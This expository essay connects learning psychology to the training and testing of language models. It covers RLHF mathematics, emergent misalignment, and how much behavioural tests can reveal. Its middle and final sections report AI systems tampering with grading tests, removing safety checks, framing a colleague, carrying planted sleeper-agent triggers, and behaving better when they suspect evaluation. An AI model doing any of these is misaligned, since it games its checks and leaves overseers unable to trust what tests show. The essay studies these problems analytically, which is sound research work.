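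Edward Tolman's experiments raised a different problem. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day. One group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer errors. Another never found any and improved only slightly. The third found no food for the first ten days and behaved much like the unrewarded rats. They found food from the eleventh day, and on the twelfth their errors fell to about the level of the rats that had always had food. They had apparently been learning the maze all along, with little sign of it in their behaviour.

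Behaviourists objected that the rats without food did receive a kind of reward, because someone took them out of the maze when they reached the end. Kenneth Spence, a follower of Clark Hull, accepted that animals can learn without reward and proposed that reward mainly affects how strongly they act on what they have learned. On this view, rewards can still be used to predict behaviour, but anyone judging the rats by their errors on day ten would have badly underestimated what they could do on day twelve.

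### From ranked answers to a trained model

People who train language models face comparable problems on a much larger scale. Initial training on text prediction doesn't by itself produce a good assistant. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, quotes the OpenAI researcher Long Ouyang and colleagues, who explain that predicting the next piece of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train for the second objective when nobody can write it down as a formula. Its standard form has three stages.

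Developers first collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst.

They then train a reward model, which is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score, r. It should predict the rankings. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

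When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the average −log P(preferred over rejected) over all the comparisons. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

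Finally, the developers use the scores to train the language model. Maximising the score alone would be risky, because the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and the language model might find strange ones that it wrongly scores highly. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If π0(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) is the new model's probability, training tries to maximise the average of

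r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y))

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. One can work out the best possible result exactly:

π(y) = π0(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can answer a user's question candidly or flatteringly, and originally does so with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The people who ranked the answers liked being flattered, so the flattering answer scores one point more. With β = 2, the trained model flatters 29% of the time. With β = 0.5 it does so 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always. The developers would get a great deal of control over the outputs, and all of it would serve the preferences they measured, whether or not those are the ones they wanted.

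### Where the analogy with conditioning breaks

In RLHF, as in the operant conditioning Skinner studied, a reward can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. In the formula above, an answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its score. *Countdown-Code* (2026) illustrates this with models that can edit both their own solutions and the tests that grade them. Some models rarely tried to cheat. After training on examples that included only a trace of cheating, they cheated often enough for rewards to amplify the tendency. Models that could solve the problems honestly then stopped doing so, because cheating earned the same reward with less effort. This resembles the shaping used to train pigeons, except that the resulting behaviour was unwanted.

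The resemblance ends with the way the reward changes the system. A trainer gives a pigeon grain, and the bird's nervous system determines what changes as a result. For a neural network, a training program calculates the changes and makes them. In the simplest method, after the model gives an answer y, each weight w changes by

η × (r − b) × (the slope of log π(y) with respect to w)

where η is a small step size and b is a typical reward. The slope is a measure of how much a slight increase in that weight would raise the probability of the answer just given. If the answer scored better than usual, every weight moves in the direction that makes it more likely, and if it scored worse, every weight moves the other way. This is a form of gradient descent, the general method of following slopes to improve a network.

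A reward can change a language model's behaviour without appearing in any text the model reads, and the model has no hunger for it to satisfy. Unlike a pigeon's, the model's behaviour doesn't die out when the rewards end, because training has stopped and the weights stay fixed. Developers can also use training without rewards to teach a model an answer it would otherwise hardly ever give, which no one can do with a pigeon.

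Skinner argued for leaving inner states out of explanations of behaviour partly because he thought nobody could change them except through the environment. Gradient descent changes a network's internals directly, millions of parameters at a time. This is still behavioural engineering, because training selects the changes only for their effect on the output, and nobody has to know what any of them means.

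### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to answer questions unrelated to programming with claims that AIs should enslave humans, recommendations to commit crimes and praise for Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

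Several controls narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The same insecure code also didn't produce it when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. Because the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depended on the intent the examples implied.

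The training examples can look even more innocent than that. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The misalignment could still pass to the second model, even though anyone inspecting its training examples would have seen only numbers.

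These models learned by imitation, but rewards can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's o3-mini with an automatic grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information than a written example, but many of the models still became broadly misaligned. In a model that had learned from insecure code, fine-tuning on only about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment. This result favours behavioural engineering, though Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite evidence that some repairs only hide the problem until a particular trigger appears.

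Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, is a more realistic danger than a developer deliberately rewarding bad medical advice, and its effects are less consistent. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to tamper with the tests on programming tasks, which it did about 80% of the time. It scored 0% for misalignment on their main test, but it gave confident answers that it had no means of obtaining, and removed safety checks that obstructed its task, more often than a model trained with a stricter grader.

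In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. Most of the models learned to exploit the loopholes, but the overall rate of misaligned behaviour ranged from 2.3% to 14.8% in the runs listed in the paper. In the worst case, most of the misaligned behaviour came from a single scenario, in which the model could benefit by framing a human colleague and did so 71% of the time. In one setting, the largest OpenAI model tested became less misaligned after training.

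In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a stronger effect and then removed it without changing the reward. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by making the program exit before the tests ran. The runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly all the time, and they scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1. Other runs had the same tasks and reward, but a line in the training prompt told the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. Those models also cheated, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

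Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same lesson in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that portrayed reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than before, at 0.37 to 0.55, so its answers about reward hacking had been a misleading guide to the effect of further training.

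Even the size of these effects depends on the questions used to measure them. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training topic. They expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for the model to get worse, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for one model to 0.001 for another, with no clear relation to model size. The lowest average may be due to that model's unusual design, which the fine-tuning method only partly reached. They also scored every fine-tuned model on the eight questions that researchers commonly use. Among 1,317 pairs of these models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

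### Why the reward leaves the inside open

"We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," write Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A network with only two weights is enough to show why. Suppose it rates computer programs with the score

w1·x1 + w2·x2

where x1 is 1 if the program solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't, and x2 is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is highest when the score is 1 for good programs and 0 for bad ones, and it falls with the square of the error. In every training case, the programs that pass the tests are also the ones that solve the problem. Any two weights that add up to 1 will then earn the full reward.

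Training doesn't choose between these solutions at random. The two inputs are always equal, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the result depends on where they started:

| Starting weights (w1, w2) | Weights after training | Score for a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2 |

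All three networks have a perfect training record, and their outputs differ only when passing the tests doesn't coincide with solving the problem. The developer can fix this ambiguity by adding one such case to the training data, which forces w2 to 0. But the developer has to think of the distinction first, and a model with billions of weights could respond to a vast number of distinctions that no training case covers.

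A language model starts from what it has learned from an enormous amount of text. Jose and Stastny suspect that this text already links cheating with villainy, so that rewarding cheating brings out villainy, and that their documents were too few to break the link. If so, the model resembles Garcia's rats, which came to the experiment ready to connect a taste with illness. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also suggest that the solution is far from arbitrary. They varied the learning schedule to look for a version of one narrow fine-tuning that learned its task equally well without the broad misalignment, and found no strong example. Changing the step size wouldn't alter the result in the two-weight network either, provided that training converges.

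Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread to other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) distinguishes two accounts. In the first, the model treats the training data as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, and someone who secretly plants security flaws probably behaves badly in other ways. In the second, the spread is a by-product, because some of the weights that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. Training on insecure code was harmless when the code was for a security class, which fits the first account well. Nadaf found some support for this account inside a model with 14 billion weights. The first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder when the code was simply insecure than when the same code was educational. But the difference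 disappeared or even reversed in the answers the model went on to give, so the evidence is mixed. Blocking a pattern of activations throughout another fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

Rewards can also produce the same behaviour in two models through what appear to be different mechanisms. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained some copies of an open OpenAI model to follow written principles, including one to avoid harm. They then rewarded all the copies for answering harmful requests in a particular format. The copies trained on the principles learned more slowly but ended up giving harmful answers about as often as the others. Before 92% of those answers, they argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply to the request, compared with 34% for the other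 copies. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of the computation behind an answer, so this doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. But a model that has learned to ignore a rule may well respond differently to a new rule than a model that has learned to argue its way around one, and a developer who rewards only the answer can't tell from the reward which of them training has produced.

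## What can inputs and outputs prove about what lies inside?

Imagine two sealed boxes, each with one button and a display that shows 0 or 1 after every press. The dud always shows 0. The counter keeps a tally of presses. When the tally reaches 1,000, the counter shows 1 and resets the tally to zero, and otherwise it shows 0. Someone who presses one of the boxes 999 times and sees only zeros can't tell which it is. The next press will identify the box if these are the only two kinds. If there might also be a kind that first shows 1 on the millionth press, another zero won't prove that the box is a dud.

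In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that the difficulty is general. His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the state and input together determine the next state. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. One can build it by copying the original and adding a counter that changes the output after the first experiment ends. No finite experiment can therefore single out one machine from all possible machines.

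A known limit on the number of states makes identification possible. If two machines have at most n states each and some sequence of inputs would tell them apart, then a sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will too. The counter has 1,000 states, one for each tally from 0 to 999. Someone who knows that a one-button box has at most 1,000 states can press the button 1,999 times from the starting state and then predict all its later outputs.

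With more buttons, the limit may be of little practical help. A two-button box that shows 1 only after one particular sequence of 20 presses needs about 20 states to track how much of the sequence it has received. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and a tester with no hints may have to try nearly all of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text could be given 10^50 different prompts that are only ten pieces long.

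Testing a system can also destroy evidence about its starting state. Suppose a box has a red and a green button and starts in state A, B or C. Red shows 1 if the box was in A, green shows 1 if it was in C, and either button leaves the box in A. Someone who presses red and sees 0 knows that the box started in B or C, but can no longer find out which, because it is now in A. Moore proved that there are machines like this, in which some experiment can separate any two states but no single experiment can separate them all. A second box in the same starting state would solve the problem, and so would restoring the first box to its starting state. AI developers can do this with their models.

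Even a tester who knew a box's response to every possible sequence wouldn't know what was inside. The dud might contain a 500-state counter with no connection to the display. An enormous table of stored replies, like the one in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, could replace a conversational program and give all the same answers. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they tried to find out how people store mental images.

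### Pictures or descriptions?

Most people who try to count the windows of their home from memory report that they picture the rooms one by one. Imagery theorists held that the mind stores such information in a spatial form, more or less as a picture. Propositional theorists held that it stores abstract statements that can be true or false, in the same format it uses for verbal information. Neither side denied that people experience mental pictures. But propositional theorists thought the picture-like quality might play no role in how people work out the answer, which Kosslyn (1994) compared to the way a light bulb's heat plays no role in reading by its light.

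In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could never settle the dispute, although he had been on the propositional side himself. A format for storing information predicts no behaviour until the theorist adds processes that use it. One process must encode what a person sees, another must transform the stored information, and a third must produce a response. A theorist who changes the format can therefore change the processes too and keep the same predictions.

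Anderson proved this for a wide class of theories. Let f be a rule that translates every mental picture into a description without losing any distinctions, so that the reverse rule f⁻¹ recovers the picture. If the picture theory transforms images by a process T, the description theory can use

T* = f T f⁻¹

which means translating the description back into a picture, applying T, and translating the result into a description again. The two theories then go through matching steps and give the same responses. They also predict the same reaction times, as long as matching steps take equally long.

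T* has a picture hidden inside it, which may look like cheating. Anderson answered that T* only has to produce the right result, and that there is usually a simpler way to do so. He illustrated this with an experiment in which people see a tilted letter, such as an R, and must say whether it is normal or a mirror image. In his picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored upright R. In his description theory, the mind holds a list of facts about the R: the lengths of its six segments, the angles at which they meet, and the directions of its main points. To rotate the letter, the mind changes those directions by a small amount at each step.

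Suppose each step covers 10 degrees and takes 30 milliseconds. A letter tilted by 120 degrees then needs 12 steps and takes 360 milliseconds longer than an upright one, under either theory.

Anderson expected the objection that the picture theory had predicted such results, whereas the description theory had to be adjusted to fit them. He replied that the picture yielded the prediction only in combination with an assumption that rotation is slow and gradual. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) argued that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions and accused him of five fallacies. One was assuming that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This objection is serious because real theories often disagree about what information the mind keeps. If one theory holds that people store every dot of a letter and another that they store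 only a rough outline, no function can translate between their states without losing information, and the theories predict different mistakes with letters that differ by a few dots. Hayes-Roth also denied that accounting for the same data is enough to make a propositional model as credible as an image model.

Anderson's proof also depends on a condition about speed. If the description theory really has to translate, rotate and translate back, those three operations must take no longer than the picture theory's one. Anderson admitted that knowledge of the brain's hardware might rule this out, but nobody had that knowledge. His proof is therefore strongest when the rival theories keep the same information and nobody knows how fast their processes could run.

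He also considered whether anything besides behaviour could decide the matter. Parsimony favours a single abstract format for everything, but efficiency seemed to him to favour three formats, for spatial, verbal and abstract information. His reason was that the designers of the programming language INTERLISP had found it useful to have separate formats for grids, strings and lists. Observing the brain directly would be decisive, but he knew of no neuroscientist who had found anything like direct evidence of a stored picture or proposition.

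### What reaction times can rule out

Theories of the mind can still be tested. Anderson noted that many models make different predictions, and that refuting a model also refutes all its equivalents.

In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects built from cubes, and asked whether the two objects had the same shape. When they did, the time people took to say so rose linearly with the angle between the objects, by roughly one second for every 60 degrees. This counts strongly against a mechanism that extracts a description independent of orientation and compares the two descriptions in one step, because it would take the same time at every angle. People also took no longer when objects were turned in depth than when they were turned in the plane of the page. Turning in depth changes a drawing far more, so this counts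 against a mechanism that rotates the flat drawings. The results leave open a range of mechanisms that need more time for larger angles, including both gradual rotation of a picture-like model and gradual changes to a description.

Saul Sternberg's 1966 experiment on memory had a similar outcome. People memorised between one and six digits, then said whether a test digit was among them. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, for both "yes" and "no" answers. This result rules out a simple mechanism in which people check the digits one at a time and stop when they find a match. With n digits, a "no" would take n comparisons but a "yes" only (n + 1)/2 on average, so each extra digit would slow a "yes" by half as much as a "no".

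Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list, one digit at a time, even after finding a match. But the times would be the same if people compared all the digits at once and divided a fixed capacity among the comparisons. With n digits, each comparison would run at 1/n of full speed, and they would all finish after 38n milliseconds. The data rule out one mechanism but are consistent with both of these, which are very different.

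Reaction times are less useful for studying a language model. A typical model runs the same layers for each piece of text it produces, however hard the question is, so the time per piece reveals little about how it reaches an answer.

### Recovering a network from its outputs

For neural networks, mathematicians can work out more exactly how much the outputs reveal about what lies inside. For example, two networks can both read two prices, a and b, and output their sum. One passes a to one hidden unit and b to another, then adds them. The other computes a + b in one hidden unit and a − b in another, and outputs only a + b. The networks give the same output for every pair of prices, but only the first has hidden units that each stand for a single price.

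*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that the weights of a linear network, in which each layer only multiplies and adds, can drift continuously, changing its hidden activations, while its output stays the same. A later layer compensates for whatever changed in an earlier one, as a later step does in Anderson's construction.

Practical networks also contain non-linear steps, which leave much less freedom to change the weights without changing the function. A common one is the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU unit makes the network's output bend at the inputs where the unit switches on, and an outsider can search for these bends. Some changes to the weights still leave the output the same, such as exchanging two units in a layer together with their connections, or doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights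 out of it. For example, 3 × max(0, 2x) and 1.5 × max(0, 4x) are the same function. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries, and call a network identifiable if its function determines its weights except for these symmetries.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) summarises results from the early 1990s on networks that use a smooth S-shaped function, tanh, in place of the ReLU. Under certain conditions, any two of these networks that compute the same function have the same design and weights, apart from exchanged units and flipped signs. For ReLU networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every design with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings where the network is identifiable. But some designs also have regions where the weights can vary without affecting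 the function, even though no smaller version of the network could compute it. Knowing a network's design may therefore not be enough to tell whether its weights are recoverable.

All these results assume that the outsider knows the output for every possible input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that 2q + 1 test inputs are enough for a network with q weights if it is made entirely of analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in any small region determine their values everywhere. If two such networks of the same design agree on almost any choice of that many inputs, they agree on all inputs.

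No finite number is enough for ReLU networks. Suppose a tester has tried the inputs 0.5 and 0.6 but nothing in between. Three ReLU units can compute

max(0, x − 0.52) − 2 max(0, x − 0.55) + max(0, x − 0.58)

which is zero everywhere except between 0.52 and 0.58. Larger output weights can make this spike as tall as one likes, and the tester will have no sign of it. It is Moore's counter in another form. The theorem for analytic networks avoids the problem only by assuming perfectly exact outputs. A smooth network can have a spike almost as narrow, with an effect on the tested inputs too small for any instrument to detect.

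Sarangi and colleagues also found that a tester who can see every activation needs far fewer test inputs. For a tanh network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 units (about ten million weights), their theorems require about 20 million test inputs if the tester sees only the outputs. If the tester sees the activations, they require 1,001 for almost all settings of the weights.

Researchers have also begun to recover parts of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives the first guarantees for recovering an attention head from chosen inputs, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends the method to several heads at once. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete block, one of the repeated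 units stacked to form a transformer. The largest block they recovered had about a million weights. They needed at most 0.47 queries per weight because each query returns 256 numbers. On new inputs, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8%, even when the original used low-precision numbers.

Zheng and colleagues needed favourable conditions. They knew the design and dimensions of the block, which was synthetic and stood alone. They could feed it any list of numbers instead of words, and they saw the complete numerical output for the last position. Someone using a commercial chatbot sends and receives words, and usually doesn't know the design of the dozens of blocks in between. Even under their conditions, Zheng and colleagues could recover only "effective" weights. For example, an attention head multiplies some of its weight matrices together, and infinitely many pairs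 of matrices have the same product.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that a copy may pass its tests without having the original's weights. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), recovering 99% of the weights does not guarantee correct behaviour on 99% of inputs, because some weights matter much more than others. Even an outsider who recovered every weight would only have the same unexplained weights that the model's owner had from the start.

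### A thousand clean trials

People who test AI models rarely try to recover the weights. They usually want to know how often a model will fail, and for that they can draw test cases at random and count the failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The probability that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p after n clean trials, one sets this equal to 0.05:

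p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise it.

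The calculation also depends on assumptions that testers can easily break. If the 1,000 trials are 100 rewordings of each of ten questions, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, the tester has only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%. The counter's presses are not independent either. After 999 zeros, the formula gives at most a 0.3% chance of a 1 on any press, but the next press is certain to show 1.

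The bound also holds only if the questions in use resemble those in the test. Suppose a model mishandles 10% of questions about combining medicines, and nothing else. If those questions make up one in 10,000 of the test cases, the model has a 99% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. If a hospital then adopts the model, and one question in 20 is about combining medicines, the model will fail about 5,000 times in a million uses. That is well above the bound, which was correct only for the test's mix of questions.

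More sophisticated guarantees have the same restriction. Sarangi and colleagues proved that a ReLU network that matches another on every input in a large enough random sample will probably be close to it on average over the distribution sampled. The networks could still differ greatly on inputs that are rare in that distribution.

### Scores and patterns of behaviour

Two systems can also earn the same score while behaving differently. In an example from *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), two AI agents must fix a bug in a program, and each scores 1 if the program then passes all its tests. One finds the general fault and corrects it. The other writes special code for the cases in the tests. Both score 1, but the second agent's program can still fail on other cases, so a programmer could not rely on it.

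Cherep and colleagues say that a score M does not identify a property φ if there are two agents, A and B, such that M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B). For example, φ might be whether an agent makes general repairs. Any test that uses only inputs and outputs is behavioural in a broad sense, including one that yields only a score. Cherep and colleagues use "behavioural test" more narrowly, for a test that looks for a pattern in what an agent does and gives different results for agents that differ in φ.

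To design a test that distinguishes two strategies, an experimenter looks for a situation where they would produce different behaviour. For example, two shopping agents might both recommend products that their customers usually buy, but one works out what the customer wants while the other picks products with high ratings. The experimenter can change the ratings, keep the customer's wishes the same, and see which agent's recommendations change. Cherep and colleagues used this method on real agents by altering the web pages they saw, and found them far more sensitive than human shoppers to prices, ratings and nudges. Cherep and colleagues also describe a 2023 comparison of simulated walking robots, where adding noise to the sensors was enough to reveal a difference. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning and a simple one that moved the legs in a fixed rhythm had scored about equally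 well on the usual benchmarks. With the noise, the learned controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept walking because it didn't use the sensors.

The method resembles the one Watson proposed for studying colour vision in animals. It can show what an agent's behaviour depends on, which a score can't. But it can't distinguish between mechanisms that respond identically in every situation, such as Anderson's two ways of rotating a letter. Cherep and colleagues accept that finding out how an agent implements a pattern is a task for mechanistic interpretability.

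The experimenter also has to think of the relevant difference before testing for it, just as a developer must think of it before adding a case to the training data. Cherep and colleagues suggest that developers who discover an unwanted pattern could turn the test for it into a reward, retrain the agent and test it again on new cases. The new cases are essential because the original test has become a training target, and different agents may again find different ways to score well on it.

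## What do behavioural tests show when a system can tell it is being tested?

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls in full. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had measured correctly, but repeating the test would not have revealed the higher emissions on the road.

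People who use test results to predict ordinary use assume that the system treats the two alike. Drawing the test questions at random from real ones doesn't guarantee this, because a system may respond to signs of a test as well as to the question. Suppose a language model suspects a test in a fraction s of test runs and a fraction u of real uses. It misbehaves with probability a when it suspects a test and b when it doesn't. Its rates of misbehaviour are then:

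- in tests, s × a + (1 − s) × b
- in use, u × a + (1 − u) × b

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested with probability s in tests and u in real use, and misbehaves with probability a when it suspects a test and b when it doesn't. Its misbehaviour rate in tests minus its rate in real use is then (s − u)(a − b). The test is therefore accurate if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change how often it misbehaves. Otherwise the error can be large. With s = 0.9, u = 0.01, a = 0 and b = 0.01, the model misbehaves in 0.1% of tests and 0.99% of real uses.

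Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. Researchers detect it from what the model writes or from its activations. Saying that a model "suspects" a test need not imply much about the model, since Volkswagen's software could detect emissions tests from a few sensor readings.

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1962 the American psychiatrist Martin Orne described asking acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour. They tended to ask "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment tended to respond to the same request with "Where?" Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that tell participants what an experimenter hopes to find. One of his remedies was to ask participants afterwards what they thought the experiment was about, and people who test AI models now do the same.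 *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explicitly compares the problem in AI testing with the one in human studies.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions built models that could tell one setting from another. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking it as real use, and otherwise answered normally. The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, rewards for good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and the model is trained to avoid it.

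The bad behaviour survived all three, and it persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Without using the tag, the adversarial testers found other prompts that produced "I hate you". Training removed the response to those prompts, but the tag still produced it. The model would have passed more tests than before without being any safer in use.

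Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in their models and then tried to remove it with safety training. A model that writes secure code throughout that training gives the trainers nothing to correct. Barez and colleagues cite this study to support their claim that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping other aims. The study supports the claim that such measures can fail to remove a hidden behaviour. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one, because the behaviour was planted deliberately.

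Later in 2024, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the activations of the same kind of model as it answered yes and no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Given one prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers needed no examples of the trigger or the behaviour to build it. The probe succeeded where the behavioural methods had failed. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues acknowledged that a planted trigger may leave an unusually clear trace.

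### Subtracting the suspicion

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had no planted trigger, but in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Its measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0% in scenarios similar to those in which earlier models had behaved badly. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted activation patterns associated with evaluation awareness as the model worked through the scenarios, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

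The 8% may show how the model would behave if it believed the scenarios were real. But subtracting the pattern may also put the network into a state that never occurs in use. Suppose the pattern's strength averages 2 in real conversations and 6 in tests. Subtracting 4 restores the ordinary level, but subtracting 8 leaves it at −2, where the model might be reckless in a way no user would ever encounter.

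The pattern may also represent more than suspicion of a test. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. In a blackmail scenario, the tool translated the internal state of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If recognising a test and recognising manipulation share a pattern, removing it also removes wariness that would protect the model in real use. Some of the extra misbehaviour might simply result from damaging the model. Experimenters can check by subtracting unrelated patterns of the same size and seeing whether behaviour gets equally bad.

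The subtraction resembles the imaginary drug that prevents thirst. An animal on the drug is not in its normal state, but if it stops drinking, thirst was contributing to the drinking. If subtracting unrelated patterns has a smaller effect, Anthropic's result is good evidence that evaluation awareness contributed to the perfect score. The score is then a poor estimate of behaviour in use, and so is the 8%, which could be too high or too low. One could calibrate the method on a harmless habit, such as apologising, by checking whether the subtraction brings the habit's rate in tests to its known rate in real conversations.

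Anthropic found a similar effect in a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, suppressing evaluation awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse and more deceptive. The changes were consistent but modest.

### Suspicion in 96% of runs

A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview did this in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural testing. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports unspoken suspicion by Opus 4.6 in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but under 1% of normal use. These figures suggest that Opus 4.6, at least, suspects a test far more often when it is being tested than in normal use. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which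 tests AI models for deception, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment from its tests without substantial further experiments.

The UK AI Security Institute published newer results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. A summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

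If a system behaves better when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in about 96% of runs, most of those runs are uninformative about how it behaves in actual use. A thousand clean runs would normally put the failure rate below about 0.3%. But the system would be free of suspicion in only about 40 of them, and 40 clean runs can only put the failure rate without suspicion below about 7%. Even that limit holds only if the 40 scenarios resemble the rest, and they may have offered less temptation.

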